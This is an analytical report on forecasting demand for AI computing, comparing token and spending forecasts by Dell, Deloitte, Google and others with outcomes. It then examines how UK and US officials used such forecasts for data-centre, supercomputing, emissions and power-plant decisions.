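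Providers can measure use directly, but only by their own customers. In June, Anthropic (2026) published the latest edition of its Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude. The company samples conversations throughout the day, and software assigns each one to a work task and to the occupation that usually performs it. The figures for software developers' access exclude use of Claude through cloud companies.

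Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations make up about 30% of Claude use, although those occupations account for 4% of US employment. That is roughly ten times as many conversations per worker as in all other occupations combined. The ratio is imprecise because it compares Claude's worldwide use with American jobs, and Claude is especially popular with programmers. But Anthropic's January 2026 edition found that US states with more computer and mathematical workers use Claude more.

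Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by the occupation the task belongs to, not by the user's industry. If a manager at a bank asks Claude to write a program, Anthropic counts the conversation as computing, while the Census Bureau counts the bank under finance. The mix of tasks can also differ widely from the mix of users' jobs. Managers made up 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey of its users, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions. Anthropic's data can therefore show which kinds of work use AI most, but not how much each industry uses.

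OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, covers more providers but misses usage in those companies' own apps. Epoch AI cites an OpenRouter report on 100 trillion tokens of traffic, in which the average request had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Requests from coding agents averaged about 25,000 input tokens. If one request in ten were that long, those requests would account for about 40% of all input tokens.

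### How much each adopter uses

The heaviest reported use is at technology companies. Meta's reported average, for example, is about 24 million tokens a day per employee. An office worker who sent 20 requests a day of OpenRouter's average size would use 136,000 tokens, about 1/170 as many.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 employees' agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. At six to one, an Anthropic employee with a 40-hour week would direct 240 agent hours, 160 times the executives' average.

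Neither Anthropic nor Meta is a typical software firm. Anthropic sells the product its staff are using. Meta's figure reached Epoch AI through press reports. Executives may use AI less than their staff. A fair guess is that an ordinary software company uses 10 to 100 times as much AI as an adopter in retail or construction, though nobody has published the records needed to check this. Among UK adopters, only 10% told the ONS that they used AI extensively, and 15% said that more than half their employees used it in their daily work.

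Conversations in the same products also differ widely in token use. In the June data on Claude's chat app and its agent for office work, a conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations use 2.07 times as many tokens as those of the worst-paid third. But pay is a poor predictor of token use for any single occupation. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about one-twentieth as many tokens.

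All these comparisons understate the difference in compute. Customers used Opus, Anthropic's family of larger models, for 54% of sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but for only 10% of chat and office conversations. Larger models use more compute per token, so programmers probably account for a larger share of compute than of tokens.

### Adoption as a predictor of compute use

In the US figures, the adoption rate in information is about 2.8 times that in retail. In the British figures, the rate in information and communication is about 4.5 times that in construction. If an adopter in software used even 20 times as many tokens as one in construction, token use per firm would differ by a factor of 90, and adoption would account for a third of that gap on a logarithmic scale. If the adopter in software used 160 times as many, adoption would account for less than a quarter.

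Higher adoption does not always mean a larger share of extensive users. In the ONS survey, 49% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. But only 9% of the large adopters call their use extensive, compared with 17% of the small ones. Multiplying the two rates gives similar shares of extensive users, 4.4% of large firms and 4.8% of small ones. Large firms were more often unsure how to answer, so their true share may be higher.

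Some industries also adopt AI widely but use it for tasks that need few tokens. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that 45% of UK property firms use AI, the second-highest rate of any sector. A forecaster who allocated chips by adoption rate would give property firms more than almost any other sector, although describing a house takes far fewer tokens than writing a computer program.

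Rising adoption has also contributed little to the growth in AI use. The Census Bureau found no significant change in the information sector's adoption rate between December 2025 and May 2026, while Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about half between the end of March and May. Across all US employers, adoption grew 1.45-fold in the year to November, while worldwide token volumes had been growing about 10-fold a year. If both rates applied to the same customers, new adopters would explain only about a sixth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The customers differ, since much of the traffic comes from consumers and other countries, but better-matched data are unlikely to close so large a gap.

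Adoption, however, is easy to forecast. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes a study in which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expected AI use with the use they reported six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI by the following spring, and just over 21% were. Firms were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%. These errors are tiny compared with the uncertainty about tokens per adopter, so better adoption surveys would do little to improve compute forecasts.

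### How concentrated use is

A small share of the world's workforce could account for most token use. If 19 million software engineers, fewer than two-thirds of the world's total, used tokens at Meta's average rate, their use would equal Exponential View's estimate of world traffic. Most engineers use much less than that.

Estimating software's share of tokens requires its share of conversations and the number of tokens per conversation. The table shows the estimates for a provider like Anthropic, where software accounts for about 30% of conversations, and for a hypothetical provider with a more general audience, where it accounts for 5%.

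| Tokens in a software conversation, compared with others | Software's share of tokens, if 30% of conversations | Software's share of tokens, if 5% of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 30% | 5% |
| 3 times as many | 56% | 14% |
| 10 times as many | 81% | 34% |
| 30 times as many | 93% | 61% |

Software chats could plausibly use three times as many tokens as the typical chat, since chats that build apps use three times the median. Coding agents use far more tokens than chat, so software probably accounts for more than half of Anthropic's tokens. Software's share of the whole market is much less certain and could be anything from about a tenth to well over half.

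The other large use, AI summaries in Google's search results, may not belong to any industry. Google serves about a quarter of the world's tokens by Exponential View's count, and Epoch AI thinks these summaries probably make it the largest producer of tokens. A sector model based on companies' adoption rates leaves them out, because no business or worker decides to buy them. One product decision by Google could change the world total more than doubling use in most industries would.

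### How quickly shares have changed

eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports large shifts in Claude use between January and August 2025. Educational tasks rose from about 9% of use to more than 12%, while business and financial tasks fell from 6% to 3% and management tasks from 5% to 3%. A forecaster who had divided the August total by January's shares would have doubled the figure for business and finance. A falling share does not mean falling use, however. If the total had more than doubled in those eight months, business and financial use would have grown as well.

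Software's share seems steadier, but the work has moved between products. Coding made up more than a third of Claude use in August 2025, 35% of conversations on Claude.ai (Anthropic's chat site) in February 2026, and about 30% of use in the June edition. The trade publication PPC Land reported that after August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai but rose by 14% in direct traffic from developers' programs. Anthropic's March edition, based on 1 million conversations, also found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai use in three months, partly because coding was moving to Claude Code.

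Token demand may have become more concentrated in coding even as use of Claude.ai spread out across the economy, because the coding that left the chat site moved to agents that use far more tokens per job. In the developer data, coding's share of requests overstates its share of jobs, because Claude Code splits a job into many small requests and Anthropic's software labels each as a separate task.

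Short-term changes in use can also look like long-run trends. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations to 12% over the same period, but the fall was 12 percentage points in countries where students were on holiday and only 5 where schools were open. Personal use rises from around 35% on weekdays to almost half at weekends, and on 14 April, just before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier editions of the index each covered seven days, so a share measured before 2026 could be off by several points because of the week sampled. Anthropic now samples continuously, which should make later comparisons more reliable.

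### What concentration does to a forecast

If one use dominates demand, the error in its forecast dominates the error in the total, however many sectors the forecaster adds. Suppose a model has twenty sectors, each forecast is typically wrong by 50%, and the errors are independent. The table gives the typical error of the total when software accounts for 5%, 30% or 60% of use and the other nineteen sectors share the rest equally.

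| | Software 5% | Software 30% | Software 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty forecasts off by 50% | 11% | 17% | 30% |
| Nineteen other forecasts perfect | 2.5% | 15% | 30% |
| Software error halved, others unchanged | 11% | 11% | 16% |

If software makes up 60% of the total, halving its forecast error would almost halve the error of the total, while perfect knowledge of the other nineteen sectors would improve the forecast by less than half a percentage point. Even at 30%, software contributes more than three-quarters of the variance. A twenty-sector model is therefore mostly a forecast of how many tokens programmers will use. Officials who see twenty separate estimates may assume that the errors will cancel, and so trust the total more than they should.

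The detail is still useful if the next heavy use comes from one of the small sectors. Suppose software has 60% of use, and use in the rest of the economy grows by twice as large a factor each year. Software's share would fall below half in about seven months and to 27% after two years. This is plausible. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's non-technical staff already run agents whose full output would take them half the working week to read, and that the company closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as agents spread. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends on how many tokens lawyers, accountants and sales staff use once they begin delegating whole jobs to agents, as well as on records of programmers' token use.

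## AI demand forecasts compared with what happened, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so few forecasts of AI demand are old enough to check. The sector models from McKinsey and the UK government target 2030 and 2035, so nobody can score them yet. The forecasts that have come due are mostly from equipment makers, consultants and businesses describing their own plans. Nearly all were too low, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because usage records from a shortage can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high.

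### Ten forecasts and their results

In the transcript of Dell's *2025 Securities Analyst Meeting* (2025), chief operating officer Jeff Clarke compares figures he had shown investors two years earlier with current ones. In 2023 Dell, which sells AI servers, expected AI capital spending of $200 billion in 2025, but by October 2025 it expected more than $400 billion. Its forecast for AI hardware and services in 2027 had risen from $124 billion to more than $310 billion.

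The research firm S&P Global made a smaller revision. Its *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) raises its forecast of revenue up to 2030 by 25%, to $4.8 trillion. The analysts add up the sales of 163 suppliers, and their previous forecast relied partly on those suppliers' guidance to investors, which turned out to be too cautious. They also widened their definition of the market to include more kinds of rented custom chips, so part of the 25% increase comes from the wider definition. Chip rental made up $20 billion of the $337 billion market in 2025, and they expect it to reach $145 billion in 2030.

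In late 2025 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that the world would spend $400–450 billion on AI data centres in 2026. The largest cloud companies later planned to spend nearly $700 billion. That figure covers all their capital spending, including some leases and power contracts, so the comparison is rough. But Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, puts Google's spending for the year at $180–190 billion, at least 40% of Deloitte's world total.

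Companies predict their own spending more accurately. According to VectorShift's summary of an October 2025 earnings call, Google's parent Alphabet raised its 2025 spending plan from about $85 billion to $91–93 billion.

Each ratio in the table is the forecast divided by the outcome, or by the latest estimate if the outcome is not yet known. A ratio below 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | Method | Predicted | Outcome or latest estimate | Ratio |
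|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell, 2023: AI capital spending in 2025 | Not published | $200 billion | Over $400 billion | Under 0.5 |
| Dell, 2023: AI hardware and services in 2027 | Not published | $124 billion | Over $310 billion (new forecast) | Under 0.4 |
| Dell, undated: tokens in 2028 | Not published | 1 quadrillion | 57 quadrillion (new forecast) | 0.02 |
| Dean, April 2025: AI chips by end of 2025 | Chip supply | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million | 0.9 |
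| London Economics International, 2025: power of AI chips sold in 2025 | Chip supply, extended at industry growth rates | 7.7 GW | 14.6 GW | 0.5 |
| Alphabet, 2025: its own capital spending that year | Company plan | $85 billion | $91–93 billion (later plan) | 0.9 |
| S&P Global, previous edition: AI infrastructure revenue to 2030 | Suppliers' sales | About $3.8 trillion | $4.8 trillion (new forecast) | 0.8 |
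| Deloitte, 2025: AI data-centre spending in 2026 | Mixed market estimates | $400–450 billion | Nearly $700 billion (plans, broader definition) | About 0.6 |
| US firms, 2023: growth in AI adoption over six months | Survey of plans | Over 25% | 14% | About 1.1 |
| US firms, late 2025: share using AI the next spring | Survey of plans | Just over 20% | Just over 21% | About 0.95 |

Only five rows compare a forecast with an outcome: Dell's for 2025 spending, Dean's, London Economics International's and the two surveys. Four of the five forecasts were too low. A fair coin tossed five times gives at least four heads 19% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of bias. The sizes of the errors are stronger evidence, because the one overestimate was about 10% too high, while two of the underestimates were too low by a factor of about two.

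The forecasters also chose which misses to publicise. A company that sells AI servers benefits from telling investors that demand keeps beating its forecasts, and has less reason to mention forecasts that were too high.

### Dell's token forecast

Dell's token forecast changed the most and is the hardest to interpret. Clarke told investors in October 2025 that Dell had once modelled 1 quadrillion tokens by 2028 and now expected 57 quadrillion, adding "I'm sure we're wrong." He did not say when Dell made the earlier forecast. In a May 2025 interview with theCUBE, a technology broadcaster, he had confirmed a forecast of 35 quadrillion, so the forecast rose by more than 60% in five months. By May 2026 he was telling Dey (2026), in *Dell COO Says Agentic AI Is Breaking Cloud Economics*, that he had been "too conservative".

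The investment analyst Kindig (2026), in *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts*, estimates that by July 2026 the world was processing about 135 quadrillion tokens a year. By that estimate, usage passed Dell's 2028 figure at least a year and a half early. But Dell may not be counting the same tokens. A May 2026 article by Dell puts consumption in 2025 at just over 100 trillion tokens, yet by October 2025 Google alone was processing 100 trillion every two and a half days. Dell may have taken its number from the OpenRouter study, which covered 100 trillion tokens of traffic. If Dell's forecasts also cover only part of the market, they are not comparable with world totals. The jump from 1 to 57 quadrillion is therefore the size of Dell's revision, and its actual error could be larger or smaller.

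Kindig also reports a miss by the consulting firm Tirias Research, which in 2023 forecast 20 trillion tokens for 2024. Tirias later estimated the actual number at 667 trillion, 33 times as many. Both numbers are Tirias's own, but Google's count is also evidence that the forecast was too low. In May 2024 Google was processing 9.7 trillion tokens a month, or 116 trillion a year at that rate, almost six times what Tirias had forecast for everyone.

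Clarke blames reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He says they need at least 100 times as much computation as Dell had expected. According to the study that Kindig cites, these models produced almost none of OpenRouter's tokens at the start of 2025 and about 60% near the end.

### Google's token counts

Google has published the longest token record of any AI company, in two series. The first counts tokens across all its products, including the AI summaries in search results. Pichai gives the figure for each May, and VectorShift lists two in between. The second counts tokens that customers process through Google's API, which lets their own software call a model. Google (2025) reported 7 billion a minute in October 2025. The next figures come from Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* and *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai, and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings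 call* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports the latest figure.

| Date | All Google products (trillion tokens a month) | API customers (billion tokens a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 | |
| May 2025 | 480 | |
| July 2025 | 980 | |
| October 2025 | 1,300 | 7 |
| Early 2026 | | 10 |
| April 2026 | | 16 |
| May 2026 | 3,200 | 19 |
| July 2026 | | 22 |
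| October 2026 | | Almost 32 |

Google's monthly token count grew 49-fold in the year to May 2025 and about 7-fold in the following year. Extending the first year's growth rate would have predicted 24 quadrillion tokens for May 2026, more than seven times the actual figure. Extending the growth rate from May to October 2025 would have predicted 5.2 quadrillion, still 64% too high. Google was short of chips, so demand exceeded these counts by an unknown amount, but probably not sevenfold.

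The API series grew more steadily, by roughly 40–60% a quarter. Extending the first rise, from 7 to 10 billion, would have given a forecast of 29 billion for October 2026, about 9% too low. These are hindsight calculations, not published forecasts. They show that the same method, applied to the same company, can miss by 9% or by a factor of seven, depending on the series and months used.

Pichai also reported that the Gemini app (Google's chatbot) grew from 400 million to more than 900 million monthly users in the year to May 2026, while daily requests grew more than sevenfold. Requests per user therefore roughly tripled. A forecaster who got the number of users exactly right but held requests per user constant would have predicted only about a third of the requests.

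### Figures that were too high

In September 2026, many news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) at $70 billion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) explains that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. A forecast of $50 billion for late 2026 would have looked 29% too low in September and right in November, mostly because of this accounting difference.

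Growth rates from a single quarter are even less reliable. Kindig reports that Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in 2026 and that its revenue and usage grew in the first quarter at an annualized rate of 80-fold. That means tripling in three months, which fits a rise in annualized revenue from about $10 billion to $30 billion by the end of March. At that rate, annualized revenue would have reached $800 billion by the end of December. By May the actual figure was nearly $45 billion, and growth had already slowed.

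Market researchers have also lowered their forecasts, as Berkeley Lab's supplier of shipment data did for 2030. The best-documented overestimate of business adoption is the small one from 2023 in the table. A larger one may follow, because plans to install equipment are easier to announce than to carry out. Michael Dell told investors in October 2025 that 85% of large companies planned to move generative AI onto their own premises within 24 months, or by October 2027. At the same meeting, Clarke reported that only 1% of business leaders considered their companies mature in using generative AI, though 87% expected it to bring in revenue within three years.

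### Scoring a forecast during a shortage

During a shortage, use is only a lower bound on demand, so use below a forecast doesn't show that the forecast was too high. Even if forecasters had overestimated and underestimated demand equally often since 2023, we would be able to confirm many underestimates but few overestimates.

Prices make it possible to go further. If the market price is higher than the forecaster assumed, buyers would have used more at the assumed price. A rough correction is:

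**Demand at the assumed price = use × (actual price ÷ assumed price)^e**

Here e is the price elasticity of demand without its minus sign. The invented country's chips serve 4 trillion tokens a day. If the price of tokens is 30% above what a forecaster assumed, demand at the assumed price would have been 5.2 trillion with an elasticity of 1, and 7.1 trillion with an elasticity of 2.2, the rough upper figure derived earlier from token growth. A forecast of 6 trillion is 50% above actual use but falls inside that range. The correction works only if sellers have raised prices enough to clear the market. If they ration customers instead, demand is higher than the correction suggests.

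Chip rental prices are a common stand-in for token prices, but measures of rental prices differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that transactions in mid-October averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, or 29% higher. Switching measures partway through a comparison could make a shortage appear where there was none, or hide a real one.

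The length of a rental contract matters even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that buyers pay about $40 million a year per megawatt for contracts of three to six months, but $9.7–18.7 million for five-year contracts. If the price of a year's capacity started at $40 million and fell at a steady rate, it would have to fall by about 40% a year to average $18.7 million over five years. Ageing chips and the discount sellers give for a long commitment explain part of the gap, but it still suggests that buyers and sellers, who have money at stake, expect the current shortage to ease and prices to fall.

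One large deal shows how a shortage and a surplus can exist at the same time. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*, Elon Musk's AI company xAI leased an entire data centre of roughly 300 megawatts to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. That comes to $50 million a year per megawatt, above even the short-contract price, so Anthropic evidently needed capacity badly. But the paper also treats the deal as a warning, since a company that rents out its chips has decided it doesn't need them itself.

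Rate limits and waiting lists are more direct signs of a shortage, but they don't show its size. Google said it was still "supply constrained" in July 2026. Alphabet's backlog of signed cloud contracts rose from $106 billion to $155 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to VectorShift. Those contracts cover several years of service, so most of the backlog isn't demand that Google failed to serve that quarter. Server orders can also include duplicates, as grid connection requests do, if buyers place the same order with several suppliers.

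A company that stops using AI because its budget has run out doesn't have unmet demand, since it won't buy more tokens at the current price. Pichai said in May 2026 that many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year, and *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* cites survey evidence that about 60% of large companies were holding back their AI spending. A company that hits a provider's hourly quota with money left to spend does have unmet demand. A survey that measured only whether firms wanted to use more AI would count both kinds of company as having unmet demand.

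By November 2026, reports on the AI chip market had begun to conflict. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that rents at smaller cloud companies rose that month by 4.4% for the A100, an old Nvidia chip, by 6.7% for the H100 and by 10.9% for the newer B200. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in the same weeks. Both could be true if the surplus consists of servers sellers have not yet installed, or if rents turned down late in the month. If the surplus lasts, usage will again measure demand, and comparing it with the forecasts will begin to show which were too high.

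### Do token counts exaggerate demand?

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* makes the most detailed case that token counts overstate demand. It objects to counting the AI summaries that Google adds to search results, and argues that agents inflate the count by rereading the same material at every step and that some companies, especially in China, sell tokens below cost. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter also grow when customers switch to them from buying direct. Operators publish token counts only when the numbers are impressive, and growth rates from early 2026 cover the period when use of agents rose sharply.

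After allowing for these distortions, the paper estimates that underlying demand grows two- to threefold a year, compared with four- to sevenfold in the published counts. This estimate is a judgement, and the paper does not calculate the effect of each distortion separately. The difference matters to lenders because, in the paper's model, the data centres now planned pay for themselves only if token use roughly doubles every year for four years.

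Rereading can inflate growth in token counts. Agents on OpenRouter use about 15 times as many tokens per request as people do, so if agents went from 10% to 50% of requests, tokens would rise 3.3-fold with no increase in requests. An investor who wants to know whether customers would pay for those tokens may be right to discount them. They still matter to a utility forecasting how much power the chips draw, because rereading takes power whether or not it is useful.

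Correcting for cached input is better for estimating power use. If 80% of input tokens are cached, a token count overstates the work of processing input fivefold, but caching affects the growth rate only if the cached share changes.

Search summaries that nobody requested make Google's token total larger, but they don't explain its growth between October 2025 and May 2026. Over those months API traffic grew 2.7-fold, from 7 billion tokens a minute (about 310 trillion a month) to 19 billion (about 830 trillion), while Google's other token use, including search, grew 2.4-fold. API customers asked for their tokens, and most presumably paid for them, though some may be adding unrequested AI to their own products.

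The objection about subsidised prices is harder to answer, because few companies disclose what a token costs them, but it applies less to spending than to token counts. In late May 2026 Anthropic received about 42% of the money spent on OpenRouter for about 11% of the tokens, according to the same paper. Its customers paid roughly six times as much per token as other companies' customers, so a price war among the cheapest models would distort the token total far more than the spending total.

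Tokens are an inconsistent unit of demand. The paper puts a ten-second generated video at 350,000 tokens, about as many as 50 average text requests on OpenRouter, so a month in which people made more videos would look like a surge in demand for text.

Token counts also omit some demand, because companies increasingly run free, downloadable models on their own machines, and providers don't count those tokens. The paper raises this because such use earns nothing for the cloud companies that are borrowing to build. For forecasting chip or electricity demand, providers' counts are therefore too low.

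The paper, published in July 2026, argued that companies had just begun trying to use fewer tokens, and proposed waiting for two quarters of new data before trusting any earlier growth rate. The first new data don't show a slowdown in volume. Google's API traffic rose 40% in the three months to October, about as fast as in the quarter before. EconoTimes reports that paid token use rose 79% in November alone, but doesn't name the platforms included in that figure.

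Spending grew more slowly than token use. EconoTimes found that spending rose only 8% in November, after rising 40% in October, because the average price paid per token fell 39%. The average can fall without price cuts if customers move to cheaper models, and two cheap Chinese models gained users that month. A forecast of 8% growth for both spending and tokens would have been right about spending and 40% too low on tokens. One month is too little to establish a trend, but it fits the paper's warning that token use can soar while revenue stalls. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects the cost of inference per agentic task to rise more than fivefold through 2028 despite cheaper tokens, because agents will use many more of them.

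### Which method has done better

Forecasts covering less than a year were the most accurate, whatever the method. Dean's chip-supply estimate, Alphabet's spending plan and both business surveys were within about 10% of the actual figures. Dell's two-year forecast was too low by half, partly because it covered a longer period. Dean's estimate was 10% too low after about eight months, and at the same rate of error it would have been 27% too low after two years.

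Forecasts that started from chip supply were not always accurate. London Economics International's was too low by about half, and so was Dean's forecast of the power that AI chips would need. The growth rates and conversion factors affected accuracy more than the choice of method did.

Sector models have not been scored against actual demand. The closest available comparison involves Goldman Sachs's May 2026 forecast, which was built from simulated agent tasks. According to Kindig, it put that year's use at 5.6 quadrillion tokens a month, about half of her own estimate of 11 quadrillion. The forecast expects 47 quadrillion a month in 2028. To reach that from 11 quadrillion, token use would need to grow only about 2.1-fold a year, roughly half as fast as Google's API traffic grew in the year to October 2026.

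## Public infrastructure decisions based on demand forecasts

Power lines, power stations and public supercomputers take years to build, so officials have to commit money before anyone can check the forecasts. In the UK and the US, they have relied on demand forecasts to set national targets, keep an old power plant open and decide how much generating capacity to buy.

### The UK's 6 GW goal

In July 2025 the UK government set a goal of at least 6 GW of AI-capable data-centre capacity by 2030. It is relying largely on AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, counts five zones so far, each suitable for data centres of more than 500 MW. Five sites of 500 MW each would provide only 2.5 GW.

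The goal of 6 GW of AI capacity is a third higher than the roughly 4.5 GW of AI demand in the medium case of McKinsey's sector model. The model's total of 6.3 GW is closer to the goal but covers all computing. Clark and colleagues describe the government's estimate as a need for around 6 GW of data-centre capacity in general, compared with about 2 GW today. Tripling total capacity in four years would take growth of about 32% a year, while raising AI capacity alone to 6 GW from the 0.5 GW that DSIT's chart shows for 2025 would take about 64% a year for five years.

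The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's electricity system, expects less. In 2025 it forecast 5.2 GW of connected data-centre capacity for 2030, within a range of 3.7 to 6.3 GW. Connected capacity includes power for cooling, so the IT load would be smaller still. NESO expects these data centres to use just over 20 TWh in 2030, an average of 2.3 GW, or 44% of what their connections allow. Data-centre companies told NESO that a new site takes an average of seven years to reach full demand. If demand rises steadily over those years, a site that connects in 2028 will be drawing less than a third of its full load by 2030.

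NESO counted 72.8 GW of data-centre connection requests, 14 times its own forecast for 2030. By July 2026 the connection queue for all kinds of electricity users had grown from 41 to 125 GW, at least 80 GW of it for data centres (Bambridge, 2026, *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers*). A witness told a House of Commons committee in June 2026 that there was a worrying discrepancy within government between the regulator's figure of 50 GW and the energy department's 50 to 70 GW. But both figures count applications, which are a poor guide to how much developers will build.

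The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), which plans the power supply and sets climate policy, uses a forecasting method that leaves out most of this growth. DESNZ earlier told Parliament that it had no projections for data centres or AI. It projects total electricity demand by sector from past trends and would pick up data centres only once their consumption departed noticeably from those trends. DESNZ's *Energy and emissions projections 2024 to 2050* (2026) still extrapolates most energy use outside power generation from consumption data that ends in 2023. Data centres used only about 2% of the country's electricity, so a trend fitted to that data contains little AI growth.

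DSIT's medium forecast adds 4.5 GW of data centre capacity between 2024 and 2030. The added data centres would use about 17 TWh a year if they drew 44% of their capacity and 35 TWh if they drew 90%, which is 5% to 11% of current national electricity use. One department is promoting growth that another's demand projection mostly omits. The country may have too little clean power if DSIT is right, and the growth zones will have unused grid connections if the trend continues.

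### Twenty times more public computing

In January 2025, the government promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. The Resource is a group of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies. DSIT ties this target to the sector model, in which public-sector demand for AI computing rises up to 22-fold between 2024 and 2030 in the high-demand scenario. The promise came six months before DSIT published the model's results, so the government may have used the forecast more to justify the target than to set it.

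The 22-fold rise is also hard to reconcile with DSIT's other figures. In the medium scenario, public-sector demand only doubles, from 0.1 GW in 2025 to 0.2 GW in 2030. A 22-fold rise to 0.2 GW would have to start at about 0.009 GW, roughly the capacity of the two existing supercomputers, Isambard-AI and Dawn. DSIT probably compared future demand with the capacity of those machines rather than with current demand. That is a reasonable way to size an expansion, but it does not show that demand will grow 22-fold.

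The forecast also covers different users from those the supercomputers serve. DSIT attributes most of the public-sector growth to health care, especially inference. A hospital analysing scans needs a reliable service all day, while a research team needs many chips for a few weeks. One public AI cluster was oversubscribed by 350% in the previous year, which is better evidence for expanding research computing. Even that figure overstates demand at full cost, because researchers ask for more computing when someone else pays for it.

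A mistake about the twentyfold expansion would be much cheaper than one about the 6 GW goal, because the expansion needs about 0.2 GW and the government can buy the machines in stages. If researchers didn't use all the machines, the government could also rent the rest to companies.

### The hundredfold emissions revision

The UK government used the same demand scenarios to estimate emissions. DSIT (2025) put greenhouse gas emissions from AI computing at 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2035, less than 0.05% of the national total. Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, showed that the estimate could not be right. The high scenario had 11.2 GW of AI data centres. Running at 90% of capacity, they would use about 88 TWh a year, so 0.142 million tonnes would mean less than 2 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour. At the government's 2030 grid target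 of 50 grams, emissions would be 4.4 million tonnes.

DSIT deleted the estimate after Gabbatiss asked about it. In April 2026 it published a new estimate of 34 to 123 million tonnes for 2025 to 2035, or 0.9% to 3.4% of UK emissions. The old estimate covered a single year.

| | July 2025 estimate | April 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2035 only | 2025–2035 |
| Published range (million tonnes of CO₂) | 0.025–0.142 | 34–123 |
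| Average per year, over ten years | 0.025–0.142 | 3.4–12.3 |

Dividing the new published range by the old one gives an increase of roughly 900 to 1,400 times. Converting the new range to a yearly average reduces that to about 90 to 140 times, which agrees with the hundredfold increase reported in Bambridge's *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* (2026) and Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026). The comparison is still approximate because 2035 will have more data centres than an average year, but the grid should be cleaner.

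DSIT says it revised the figures to reflect new analysis. None of the changes it lists affects the demand forecast, so the increase came from converting computing into emissions. The high scenario for AI demand in 2035 is only 2.2 times the low one. Even an official who compared the demand scenarios carefully would have missed the far larger error in the emissions conversion.

The corrected document still seems to contain a mistake about water. DSIT projects that AI computing will consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water in 2035. The top of that range is more than the UK's total annual rainfall. Even at 5 litres per kilowatt-hour, the 88 TWh in the high scenario would require less than half a billion cubic metres, so DSIT probably wrote "trillion" instead of "billion".

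DESNZ projects that UK emissions from 2028 to 2032 will be 86 million tonnes below the legally binding carbon budget. At the average yearly rate in DSIT's new estimate, AI would emit 17 to 62 million tonnes in those five years, or 20% to 72% of that margin. These percentages are upper limits because DESNZ's projection already includes some growth in electricity demand, and DSIT's total includes emissions from making equipment, some of it abroad.

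The revision changed the government's analysis more than its plans, and the estimated need for 6 GW stayed the same. When a member of Parliament asked how the new figures fitted the carbon budget, the energy minister Michael Shanks replied that growth in data-centre demand was "inherently uncertain" and that officials would keep testing a range of forecasts (Shanks (2026), in *Carbon Emissions*). In October the government published HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), a voluntary agreement whose conditions include lower electricity bills and high environmental standards. According to Clark and colleagues, developers that meet its tests can get quicker grid connections, and "exceptionally strategic" data centres can run their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait. If many do so, emissions could exceed a forecast that assumes grid electricity.

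### The US Energy Department's 100 GW

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy estimated in its *Resource Adequacy Report* that the country would need 100 GW of new peak capacity by 2030, half of it for data centres. The department used the report to support emergency orders keeping old power plants open, including an August 2025 renewal of the order that kept the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan running past its planned closing date. The plant's owner, Consumers Energy, put the net cost at $80 million by the end of September. Federal regulators allowed the company to spread the cost across customers in the northern and central parts of the Midwest grid.

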